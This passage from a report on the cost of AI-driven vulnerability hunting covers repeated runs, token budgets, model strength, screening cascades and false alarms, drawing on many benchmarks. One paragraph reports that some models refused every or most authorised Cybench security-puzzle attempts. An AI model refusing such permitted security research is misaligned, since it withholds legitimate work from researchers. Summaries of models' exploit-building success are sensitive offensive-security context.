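The estimate follows from the earlier formulas. The chance that exactly one of n runs finds bug i is n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost exactly the chance that the next run finds bug i for the first time. In the invented program, about 37 bugs will have turned up exactly once after 1,000 runs. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.037 new bugs per run, or about $540 per new bug, which agrees with the table.

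A related formula predicts how many new bugs will be found if the number of runs is doubled. The estimate is the number of bugs seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. For the invented program, the formula predicts 37 − 18 + 6 − 2 = 23 more bugs from another 1,000 runs. Predictions become erratic beyond a doubling because the later terms grow very large. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much a language model knows from a sample of its answers, uses a version that gives those terms less weight.

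*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) provides data that suit this method. The IBM system it describes uses rules drawn from past fixes to find suspicious places in code, and a cheap model then judges each one. The system was run ten times on the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, at about $161 per run. Each run reported 134 places on average. A second run added about 32 and a third about 18, and all ten together reported 243 distinct places.

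Of those 243 places, 55 came up in only one run, so an eleventh run should add about 5.5 new ones. Each new finding would cost about $29, compared with $1.20 in the first run. Nobody confirmed the findings, so these are prices per candidate bug.

The method predicts how many bugs the same search will find, which may be far fewer than the program contains. The old version of Pillow had 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. The rules and filters in Wu and colleagues' system passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of those five, and the ten runs together reported four. The 16 vulnerabilities that never reached the model would not have been found by any number of repetitions.

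False alarms can also distort the estimate. Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, had five configurations of Claude models check small web applications five times each. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) report in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* that of the models' 158 findings that Snyk's scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that the scanner didn't report, 80 appeared in only one run. If many of those 80 were false alarms, counting them as bugs would make the next run look far more productive than it is.

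Operators can't solve this by trusting only repeated findings. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed. The estimate is reliable only for findings that someone has confirmed and checked for duplicates.

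The repeated Windows searches meet that standard. Kim and colleagues ran Sol 11 times on all 12 components, at about $2,750 per run. They counted the defects that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The average run found about 29 of these, at $93 each. Together, the 11 runs found 125 distinct defects, at about $240 each. At least 58 of those turned up in only one run, so a twelfth run should find about five more, at roughly $520 each. This estimate is rough because the runs used different disassemblers and two of them lacked some of the usual tools. Still, the cost of each new defect rises, as it did in the invented example.

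### Why different searchers find the same bugs

S(n) doesn't depend on who pays for the runs. If ten people each make 100 runs on the invented program, together they find 73 distinct bugs, the same number as one person making 1,000 runs. But each of them finds about 19.5 bugs, so if nobody coordinates, the developers receive 195 reports. About 100 of these concern the ten easy bugs, which all ten people find. The other 95 cover 63 hard bugs.

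When many people use the same tools, we should therefore expect duplicates like those Linus Torvalds complained about on the Linux security list, even if nobody copies anyone else. Duplicates also become more common as searches get cheaper and people run more of them. Ten people who each make one run would send 11 reports covering 7.5 distinct bugs, so about a third of the reports would be duplicates. With 100 runs each, over 60% would be duplicates.

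Runs can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a model always finds a bug with one of ten prompts and never finds it with the other nine. The average chance of finding the bug is 10% per run, and 100 independent runs at 10% would almost certainly find it. But if an operator picks one prompt at random and uses it 100 times, the chance of finding the bug is still 10%. Running each of the ten prompts once would find it for certain.

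In the Pillow runs, the model judged nearby places in small batches. When its judgment of one place changed from one run to the next, its judgments of others in the same batch often changed too. A batch of six findings may therefore contain much less information than six separate judgments.

Searchers who use different models find fewer of the same bugs. In the Windows tests, the seven models together found 70 distinct defects that still crashed the newer version, and only 16 of these were found by more than one model. The models differed less in which code they inspected than in whether they recognised the flaw and triggered it. For 77 of the 110 findings behind those 70 defects, another model had inspected the faulty function by the same point in its search but never reported a bug there.

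Mixing models can therefore find more bugs than running one model repeatedly. In a test by Simecek and colleagues on 95 known vulnerabilities, four passes of the best model found 65 for $128, while twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the 24 combinations together found 265 confirmed flaws, but two runs of the most productive combination found only about 60% of those flaws.

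## Longer attempts, stronger models or better search procedures

When repeated runs start finding the same bugs, an operator can instead spend its money on longer runs, a stronger model, or a search procedure that covers the code differently. To choose, it needs to know what each would find for the same money, but few tests measure this.

### What a longer attempt can do

A new attempt starts without any findings from earlier ones, while a longer attempt lets the agent test a hypothesis, see why the test failed and try a corrected version.

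Agents spend most of a session on this kind of checking. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 bug-hunting sessions by the model Qwen3.8-Flash on projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. In an average session, the agent formed 32 hypotheses and started checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of those checks and finished about nine. Checking a hypothesis took 11 times as long as forming one, so a session that ends early leaves many ideas untested.

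Models can also spend the extra time investigating code that only looks vulnerable. The same researchers modified 33 projects by adding harmless code that looked vulnerable. To reach the dangerous-looking line, an input had to contain a number whose square left a particular remainder when divided by a fixed number. No such number exists, but this is extremely hard to prove from the source code. With these decoys in place and the budget unchanged, five models found 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities. Ordinary code also has many suspicious lines that turn out to be safe, but it has no deliberate traps, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

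Long sessions have another weakness. A model can only take in so much text at once, so the harness replaces the early part of the session with a summary. If the summary records a guess as a fact, the agent may never check it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of agents that write attacks, tries to fix this by changing how summaries record unverified conclusions. It also warns that an agent with budget left doesn't necessarily keep exploring.

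*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes continuing a session only while spending more tokens on it achieves more than spending them on new sessions would. For example, if a new $5 session has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, an agent that has already spent $5 should get another $5 only if the extra money gives it a better than 10% chance.

### Success against token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how larger token budgets affect success on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost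 less than $60.

These figures don't yet show that one long attempt is better than many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would be enough for 25 short attempts. If the model had a 5% chance on every task in each short attempt, 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if the short attempts only ever solved the same 5% of tasks, repeating them 25 times would still solve only 5%.

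The choice therefore depends on whether short attempts fail through bad luck or because the task can't be done in so few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* has evidence that many hard tasks need long attempts. Across 78 hacking puzzles, the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens still needed more of them on puzzles that take a skilled person longer. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget 20 times larger, the best current models could complete tasks of about 14 hours with 80% reliability, up from about two hours.

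Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance for attacks on simulated networks. In a later AISI test, Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

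Cost per success can rise even while the success rate is still improving. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first fell as the budget grew, then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. In real bug hunting, it may start to rise sooner. A puzzle always has a solution, so a longer attempt may eventually find it, but an agent reading a file with no flaw will find nothing however long it continues.

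AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work. A crash is one such check, but many flaws don't cause one. In one version of Graylog, a log management program, an ordinary user could create an access token with an administrator's powers. The program checked whether the user was allowed to create tokens, but not whose token it was. The server's reply looked the same as for a legitimate request, so an agent had no sign that it had found a flaw.

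Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, built a benchmark of 132 flaws of this kind. With limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, the best model succeeded 23% of the time. They then gave eight models larger budgets for 20 attempts each on difficult flaws. Only eight of the 160 attempts succeeded. A fairer count is eight out of 139, because the results list 21 attempts as blocked. Returns dropped sharply after 20 minutes, and seven of the eight successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

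### Puzzles and investigations under a spending cap

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured budgets in dollars. They ran each model three times on Cybench's 39 puzzles, in which an agent breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden text. Most models had a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then checked the records to see which attempts would have succeeded within $0.80.

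| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The extra money was a worse deal than these percentages suggest. Up to the lower cap, DeepSeek's 117 attempts cost $30.43 and produced 89 successes, or $0.34 each. Raising the cap added $18.45 to the bill and 12 successes, or about $1.54 each. (The published costs per solved puzzle are higher because they appear to divide the bill for all three rounds by the number of puzzles solved in one.)

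GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles than DeepSeek v4 Flash at a lower total cost, $42.47 against $48.88. DeepSeek has a low price per token, but it used an average of 145 commands per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, so it cost more per solved puzzle.

A larger budget helped less with defensive work. The researchers also gave the models 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company, with tools for searching its logs. Doubling DeepSeek's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with about an eighth as many tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues explain that the extra budget often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key evidence. Some models also answered partly from memory, since Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the logs.

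Neither test involves looking for unknown bugs. The puzzles have known solutions, and the investigations start after an attack has happened. The tests are better evidence that the value of a longer attempt varies with the model and the task than of what extra spending would find in a real codebase.

### What a stronger model adds

In its largest published comparison of its models, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a program, in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash in each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the first tier 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the first two tiers and a handful in the third and fourth, and took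 complete control of ten fully patched programs.

Mythos Preview therefore found a little over twice as many of the milder crashes as Opus 4.6, but its launch price per token was five times as high. If the runs used similar numbers of tokens, each of these crashes cost more than twice as much to find with Mythos Preview. At the current price of Mythos 5.1, which is 60% lower, the costs would be about equal. This comparison is rough because the token counts aren't public and several crashes may come from the same bug.

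Higher spending is less likely to explain the difference in severe crashes. The price of one Mythos run would have paid for five Opus runs at each entry point. Those runs would have found more mild crashes, but Opus reached the third tier only once in 7,000 runs, so it probably wouldn't have taken over ten programs in 35,000.

The difference was even larger when the models had to exploit known flaws in Firefox. In Anthropic's $4,000 experiment, Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. At Opus 4.6's rate, 181 attacks would have cost around $360,000. For difficult attacks, running a weaker model repeatedly can therefore cost far more than paying for a stronger one. The evidence for ordinary bug finding is less clear.

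Anthropic now offers security teams newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It doesn't appear to have published their results on the 7,000 entry points, so it is unclear whether the gains have continued at the same rate.

A buyer may also be unable to use the strongest model. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of them and solved 9.4%. It solved 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but refusals caused most of the failures in the first.

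Organising agents into small teams can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model a budget of 100 agents on long tasks that ranged from mathematical proofs to exploit development. On 10 of 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 agents working alone. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that arrangement. At the same cost, the small teams beat a frontier model on half the tasks.

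### Small models on the showcased bugs

The case for better search procedures rests partly on AISLE's tests of small models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Eight models detected the flaw in the FreeBSD function, and the smallest of them cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as "robust".

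No model was best at everything. Fort also describes a short Java program that puts a user's input into a list but then reads a different, harmless item from the list. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly reported a critical flaw in it. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b got it right, although it had missed the OpenBSD flaw.

Critics objected that AISLE had removed most of the search by choosing the function for the models to examine. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared looking for a needle in a haystack with looking for a "needle with two pieces of straw". Some of AISLE's prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers wrapping around, which is central to the OpenBSD flaw.

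In a follow-up test, AISLE showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. In 12 of the 18 trials, the model still reported a vulnerability. The most common argument was that an attacker could supply a negative length, which the program's number format doesn't allow.

Fort replies that a well-designed harness narrows the search anyway by picking out promising code and showing the model one piece at a time, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do. Fort also sees the false alarms as a reason to build a better system around the model.

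This answers part of the objection, since a harness can show a model every function in a program without knowing which one is faulty. But it also shows the model all the sound functions. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model flags all ten and two-thirds of the others. A person or a tool then has to reject about 6,700 false alarms to find the ten flaws. The repaired FreeBSD function closely resembles a faulty one, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary code may be much lower, but AISLE's test doesn't measure it.

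### Vidoc's replication

Vidoc Security, which sells security software, made the task somewhat more realistic by giving two publicly available models the right file instead of the right function. The model under test divided the file into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent then examined each one. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports three attempts per flaw with each model.

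| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file-sharing server | found 3 times | found 3 times |
| Botan, an encryption library | found 3 times | found 3 times |
| OpenBSD network code | found 3 times | not found |
| FFmpeg video decoder | partly identified | partly identified |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | partly identified | partly identified |

The models used the same procedure, so the difference on OpenBSD suggests that the choice of model still matters. The best attempt on wolfSSL came close but failed. The model noticed that the program didn't check the length of a hash, but it missed the real flaw, which was that the program didn't check whether the type of hash suited the key.

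Opus 4.6's three successes on OpenBSD also suggest that much of the difficulty in Anthropic's thousand-run search was finding the right file. Vidoc's procedure may not make finding it cheaper. Scanning one file cost up to $30, whereas Anthropic's OpenBSD runs, each assigned to one file, averaged under $20. Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms the other chunks produced.

### Reading every file of phpIPAM

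In a test on phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses, Eddie Zhang didn't give the models the file. Zhang used an unpublished flaw, so no model could have learned about it from an advisory. According to MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the flaw lets users with API access run arbitrary PHP files on the server.

PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that Strix, an autonomous agent that chooses where to look, missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Frontier models found it inconsistently. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a simple harness that went through the code file by file. Almost every model Zhang tried recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file.

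The file-by-file review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix, but it was affordable because the tokens were cheap. Zhang paid mainly for electricity once the hardware was in place. The same number of tokens would cost about $13 at the $0.11 per million that AISLE's smallest model cost, and $1,200 at Mythos 5.1's full price for input tokens.

One flaw in one program isn't enough to show that this method is generally better, and PentesterLab doesn't say how many false alarms the method raised. However, the same harness found a previously unknown flaw in myVesta, a control panel for web servers, within eight hours. Reading one file at a time may work less well for flaws that involve several files, unless the model can also read the others, as Vidoc's agents could.

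Ordinary engineering can also improve a search procedure. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting system by Joseph Thacker and a colleague that at one point spent 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites. They set up a separate computer to stay logged in and pass its credentials to the agents, which could then reach the parts of each site where many serious flaws were. A stronger model or a longer run might have got past the login page more often, but it would still have spent tokens on every login.

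### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would give each approach the same dollar budget, including the cost of failed runs, to search the same complete codebases without hints. One approach might use a strong model in long sessions, another might use the same model in many short ones, and a third might have a cheap model read every file. Each would need several repetitions, because a single search can succeed by chance.

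The bugs would have to be unknown to the models, because known bugs can make a model look much better at searching than it is. Yang and colleagues normally disguise the programs in their benchmark. When they restored the real names for 20 flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%.

Reviewers would also have to judge every candidate, ideally without knowing which approach produced it, and record the false alarms and the time spent rejecting them. Published results rarely allow this. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that the public doesn't know how often Mythos wrongly flags code as vulnerable.

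The test should cover several budgets, since the best choice may change as spending rises. In Kim and colleagues' search of Windows components, bugs cost an average of $11 each with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $37 each with GPT-6 Sol. But the last third of DeepSeek's search produced two bugs, which cost about $35 each if spending was even throughout the search. An operator with $200 would have done better with DeepSeek, but one with $4,000 would probably have found more bugs with Sol.

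## Ranking and filtering code before the expensive model reads it

An operator can afford to have a cheap model read every file in a program, but a strong model finds flaws that the cheap one misses. In a cascade, a cheap step screens all the code and a costly step examines only what passes. The money saved is easy to calculate, but the number of bugs screened out is much harder to determine, and few published systems measure it.

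### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose screening costs c₁ per file. The screen passes on a share s of the files, and each of those gets a deep analysis costing c₂. The screen's recall, r₁, is the share of all bugs that lie in the files it passes on. The deep analysis then finds a share r₂ of those bugs. So:

cost per file = c₁ + s × c₂

share of bugs found = r₁ × r₂

A hypothetical program has 10,000 files and 20 bugs. Deep analysis costs $20 per file and finds 60% of the bugs in the files it covers. Screening costs $0.02 per file and keeps 5% of the files, which contain 80% of the bugs.

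| Approach | Cost | Bugs found | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep analysis of every file | $200,000 | 12 | $16,700 |
| Screen, then deep analysis of 500 files | $10,200 | 9.6 | $1,060 |
| Deep analysis of the 9,500 rejected files afterwards | $190,000 more | 2.4 more | $79,000 |

The cascade finds four-fifths as many bugs for about a twentieth of the money. The last 2.4 bugs are expensive because the rejected files contain only four bugs in total. An operator could instead use the $190,000 spent on finding them to run the cascade on 18 more programs like this one and find about 170 bugs. That doesn't help someone who is responsible for a single critical program and wants to remove every bug from it.

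A low cost per bug is weak evidence of a good screen. The cascade costs less per bug than reading everything whenever r₁ is greater than s + c₁/c₂, a threshold of 5.1% in the example. Choosing 5% of the files at random would keep 5% of the bugs on average, so almost any screen that does better than chance will lower the cost per bug. A bad screen that kept only 20% of the bugs would still bring the cost down to $4,250 per bug, but the search would find 2.4 bugs instead of 12.

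Screening also matters less when the deep analysis is cheap. If it cost 10 cents per file instead of $20, the bugs in the rejected files would cost about $400 each to find, and many operators would analyze every file. Eddie Zhang could analyze all of phpIPAM because the model ran on Zhang's own hardware.

In the formula for bugs found, r₂ applies only to bugs that pass the screen. The cascade loses nothing if the deep analysis would have missed the four dropped bugs anyway, but it loses more than the example suggests if the screen tends to drop subtle bugs that only a strong model can recognise.

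### Choosing which code to read

Anthropic's 1-to-5 file ratings work as a screen, and the operator sets s by deciding how far down the list to search. According to Carlini and colleagues, a file rated 1 has nothing in it that could be vulnerable, perhaps because it only defines constants. A file rated 5 might process raw data from the internet or check users' identities. They don't report how many bugs turned up at each rating, which would help others decide where to stop.

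Code can be filtered without a model. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) first splits a program into functions and records which functions call which. It then identifies entry points, the functions that receive outside input such as web requests, and discards every function that can't be reached from an entry point through a chain of calls. In eight open-source projects, this cut the number of functions from 64,132 to 2,281. Claude Sonnet 4 then explored the code around each remaining function and kept 586 that looked open to attack. The stronger Claude Opus 4 searched those for flaws.

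The whole search cost $1,461. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the first filter. That filter, which used no tokens, produced nearly all of the saving. Sonnet's screening accounted for 72.9% of the cost, or about 47 cents per function, while the later steps cost about 68 cents for each function that reached them. Sending all 2,281 functions to the later steps at that price would have cost about $1,540, so Sonnet's screening saved $80 at most. A screen saves money only if it costs less per function than the later steps' cost per function multiplied by the share of functions it removes.

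*Needles at Scale* (Bommarito, 2026) screened 7.2 million functions from Windows 11 without source code. The pipeline first matches functions to Microsoft's published names, then records simple facts about each, such as which functions it calls, whether it copies memory and how many calls separate it from an entry point. A cheap model receives only this summary and estimates how an attacker might reach the function and how risky it is. The final filter keeps functions that are rated risky and reachable from other programs or remote computers, and that call certain memory operations, which leaves about 22,000.

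Bommarito says nobody knows how many of those functions contain real flaws, or whether searching them would find more bugs than an uninformed search. Spot checks found two kinds of error in the top-rated group. The model sometimes predicted a memory flaw in a function with no sign of copying or writing memory, and sometimes treated code deep inside a program as if it received data from the network. The pipeline also skipped 1.7 million functions because they had no published name.

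Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, tested whether their filtering discarded flawed functions. They took 35 C and C++ projects, each with a known logic flaw that gave users access or information they shouldn't have had. Keyword rules first removed code that seemed irrelevant to security. The system then reduced each remaining function to its name, its inputs and the functions it calls, which let a model compare many more functions at once as it ranked them. This cut 186,859 functions to 6,112 and kept all 35 flawed ones.

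The deep analysis cost about $530, or nine cents per function. At that rate, analysing every function would have cost roughly $16,000. The system found only 20 of the 35 flaws across three runs. The screen discarded none of the 35, so it was the deep analysis that missed the other 15.

| Screen | Before | After | Share kept | Known flaws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, rules and model ranking | 186,859 functions | 6,112 | 3.3% | 35 of 35 |
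| OpenAnt, reachable functions | 64,132 functions | 2,281 | 3.6% | not measured |
| OpenAnt, Sonnet's screening | 2,281 functions | 586 | 26% | not measured |
| Bommarito's shortlist | 7,231,419 functions | about 22,000 | 0.3% | not measured |

A ranked list can also help an agent that normally chooses its own targets. On the same 35 projects, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 found five flaws without the list and 13 with it. With Opus 4.8, the number rose from seven to nine. False reports more than doubled in both cases, which Armillotta and colleagues attribute to the agents examining more code. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, found none of the flaws with or without the list.

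Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that using a conventional tool to pick out interesting code consistently beat giving a model whole files with the same prompt. Semgrep sells such a tool, and PentesterLab notes that it missed the phpIPAM flaw that file-by-file reading found every time. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, a system that narrows down the calls to dangerous operations in Java programs before agents try to reach and exploit them. Its cheapest version exploited 27 of 54 known vulnerabilities for $182, while an ordinary fuzzer exploited eight, though this doesn't isolate how much the filter contributed.

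### Scoring candidates

A cascade can also screen possible flaws instead of code. Theori (2025) describes how its system in DARPA's contest collected them from a conventional analysis tool and from language models, potentially tens of thousands per task. About 99.9% of the conventional tool's reports were false alarms, so it made no sense to pay for an agent to investigate each one.

Theori's system first asked a model to say, in a single token, whether a report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. The system then read the probability the model assigned to each option, rather than the answer itself, so that a report rated "likely" at 95% could be investigated before one rated "likely" at 55%. Because the probabilities varied slightly between requests, the system asked several times and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

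Each score cost about a tenth of a cent. An agent then investigated the top 20% of reports, or as many as the budget allowed, for about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost $10 and investigating the top 20% would cost $1,000, compared with $5,000 to investigate them all. Theori doesn't say how many real flaws were in the other 80%. The fixed percentage also doesn't account for how buggy a program is, so the agent may miss real flaws below the cut-off in a very buggy program and spend money investigating false alarms in a clean one.

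Two other finalists, Shellphish and Lacrosse, ranked candidates by a weighted sum of scores from several tools and models, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Combining votes from several screens can recover bugs that a single screen would drop. Suppose the hypothetical program adds a second two-cent screen that also keeps 5% of the files and 80% of the bugs, but makes its mistakes independently of the first. Sending the expensive model every file that either screen selects would keep 96% of the bugs and at most 1,000 files. The search would find 1.9 more bugs for at most $10,200 extra, or about $5,300 each, far less than the $79,000 per bug for reading all the rejected files. Requiring both screens to agree would be cheaper but would keep only 64% of the bugs. Two similar models will probably drop many of the same bugs, so a model and a conventional tool may make a better pair.

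In *Revelio*, having the cheap model read every file in seven projects cost about $85 of the $300 total. The rest went to the stronger model's attempts to trigger the most promising candidate bugs. Even a perfect, free method of choosing files could therefore have saved only 28% of the total, unless it also reduced the number of false candidates.

Improving the cheap screening step may also be easier than improving the expensive one. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a more detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. The smallest model, Gemma 4 31B, went from 13 confirmed flaws per run to 25.5, at about 25 cents per run. GPT-5.5 found 80 with or without these additions, at about $100 per run. About a third of Gemma's reports were false, but that matters less in screening because a stronger model checks the reports afterwards.

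### Calling a stronger model only after a failure

Another kind of cascade gives a whole task to a cheap model and passes it to a stronger one only if the cheap model fails. Lacrosse's system wrote patches this way. If a cheap attempt costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, and an expensive one costs $10, the average cost is $1 + 0.4 × $10 = $5 per patch, half as much as always using the expensive model.

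*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a 2026 paper on such cascades, discusses an earlier system, FrugalGPT, that matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at a fifth of the cost. It attributes the savings to the system's ability to recognise which cheap answers were good enough. A lenient check would save as much money, but only by accepting bad answers. Patches carry this risk because they can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, as some of Claude Code's did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

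Escalation is harder to use in the search itself. A crash proves that an attempt succeeded, but when a cheap model finds nothing in a file, it may have missed a bug or the file may have none. Since most files have no bugs, escalating every such file would send almost the whole program to the expensive model.

### Avoiding repeated work

After searching a program once, an operator can limit later searches to code that has changed. If 1% of the hypothetical program's files change each month, a deep analysis of those files costs $2,000 instead of the $200,000 for all of them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that LLM-based tools are slow and expensive on whole repositories, and it recommends this kind of incremental analysis.

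When a task in DARPA's contest supplied a code change, most systems focused on the changed code. Theori's system ran two agents on each change, one with the complete change and the other without the parts that seemed irrelevant to the compiled program. Theori reports far fewer false alarms with these tasks than in searches of whole programs. But the changes with planted flaws were short, while those without any ranged from 3,200 to over a million lines, so the results provide little evidence about finding a flaw in a large change.

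A new change can also make an old mistake dangerous. The FFmpeg decoder flaw began with a mistake in 2003 that became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. A model that read only the 2010 changes, and not the older code they depended on, could have missed it.

Operators can also save money by reusing text they send repeatedly. Antaeus sent its model a description of the whole project along with each function and its surrounding code, and used 15 times as many input tokens as a version that sent only the function. The project description was the same every time, but Antaeus didn't use the discount for stored text. If two-thirds of the input was shared and rereading it cost a tenth of the normal price, storing it would have cut the input bill by 60%. Providers generally reuse only text from the beginning of a request, so the shared description would have to come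 first.

Removing duplicates before an agent investigates them keeps it from studying the same flaw several times. Revelio looks for candidates that involve overlapping lines and the same type of weakness, then asks a model whether they have the same cause. Theori's system groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, then by whether the same patch fixes them. Merging two different flaws by mistake effectively drops one. This happened with the repeated flaws in shadowsocks-libev, and Zhang and colleagues explain that it is also hard to tell apart flaws that make a program hang.

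### What a screen misses

Some flaws can't be recognised from the code that contains them alone. Armillotta and colleagues give the example of a function in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, that sets how long to wait for a reply from a virtual machine. Every line is correct, but the function lacks a check, present in similar functions, that stops users with read-only access from changing settings. Such a user could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. Antaeus's ranking kept this function, but in the deep analysis the model recognised the flaw only when it also had the description of the whole project.

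Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library, that is spread across several disconnected stages of processing. A filter that checks each file separately may flag none of them. Even a file that only defines constants can matter, for example if one constant sets the size of a buffer that code in another file overflows.

Filters based on function calls can miss flaws for a different reason. Programs sometimes choose which function to call while they are running, and a tool that only reads the code may not detect the connection. It may then classify the function as unreachable by outsiders and discard it. At least two of the planted flaws in curl lay behind calls of this kind, and systems in DARPA's contest still found them.

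A system's goals can also exclude whole classes of flaws. Korda and Evron designed OpenAnt to follow outside input to dangerous operations, and they acknowledge that this leaves out missing resource limits and complex logic errors involving several components. OpenAnt reproduced 144 flaws automatically, but that number does not measure how many flaws of the excluded kinds remain.

### Estimating the missed bugs

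Nobody notices when a screen rejects a file with a bug in it, because the file never produces a report. The operator can estimate the number of missed bugs by running the deep analysis on a random sample of the rejected files:

findable bugs missed ≈ rejected files × bugs found in the sample ÷ files in the sample

Dividing the result by r₂ gives an estimate that includes bugs the deep analysis would miss.

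Checking a random sample of the rejects works well when real flaws are common among them. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, each model reviewed its own findings and discarded those it thought were false. The researchers later examined 1,232 of the discarded reports and found that 680, or 55%, were correct. A random sample of 100 would have been enough to reveal the problem. Many of the discarded reports duplicated findings that the model had kept, so the actual loss was smaller. With duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, or about 10% of the total.

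Sampling works much less well when bugs are rare. In the hypothetical program, deeply analyzing 500 rejected files would cost another $10,000 and have an 88% chance of finding nothing. That result would be only mildly reassuring, because when none of n randomly chosen files contains a findable bug, the true share of files with one could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 500 files that is 0.6%, or as many as 57 findable bugs among the 9,500 rejected files.

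Testing the screen on code with known flaws, as Armillotta and colleagues did, is much cheaper. Screening 200 flawed files at two cents each costs $4. If the screen keeps 160 of them, its recall on flaws like these is 80%, plus or minus about six percentage points. Antaeus kept all 35 flaws in its test, which is compatible with a true recall as low as 92%. Such tests may overstate recall on undiscovered flaws, because a model may remember published flaws and undiscovered ones may be harder to spot. Seven of the 35 flaws became public after the models' training data ended, but that is a small sample.

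An operator can find more bugs through random sampling by concentrating on files that only just failed the screen. If three of the four dropped bugs were in the 1,000 files just below the cut-off, deep analysis of half of them would find 0.9 bugs on average for the same $10,000. The operator should still sample some of the lowest-scoring files and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For instance, a bug found in a file that had a 1-in-20 chance of selection would count as 20 bugs.

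Bommarito's pipeline already does something similar. It draws functions at random, favoring those with higher scores, so that a search doesn't keep returning to the same few. But it draws only from functions that pass the chosen filters, so an operator who wanted to estimate how many bugs were missed would also have to sample the rejected functions.

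## What it costs to confirm that a finding is real

After a search produces a list of candidate flaws, a person or a program has to check which are real. Checking them often costs more than finding them, and how much more depends largely on the kind of flaw.

### Review costs and false candidates

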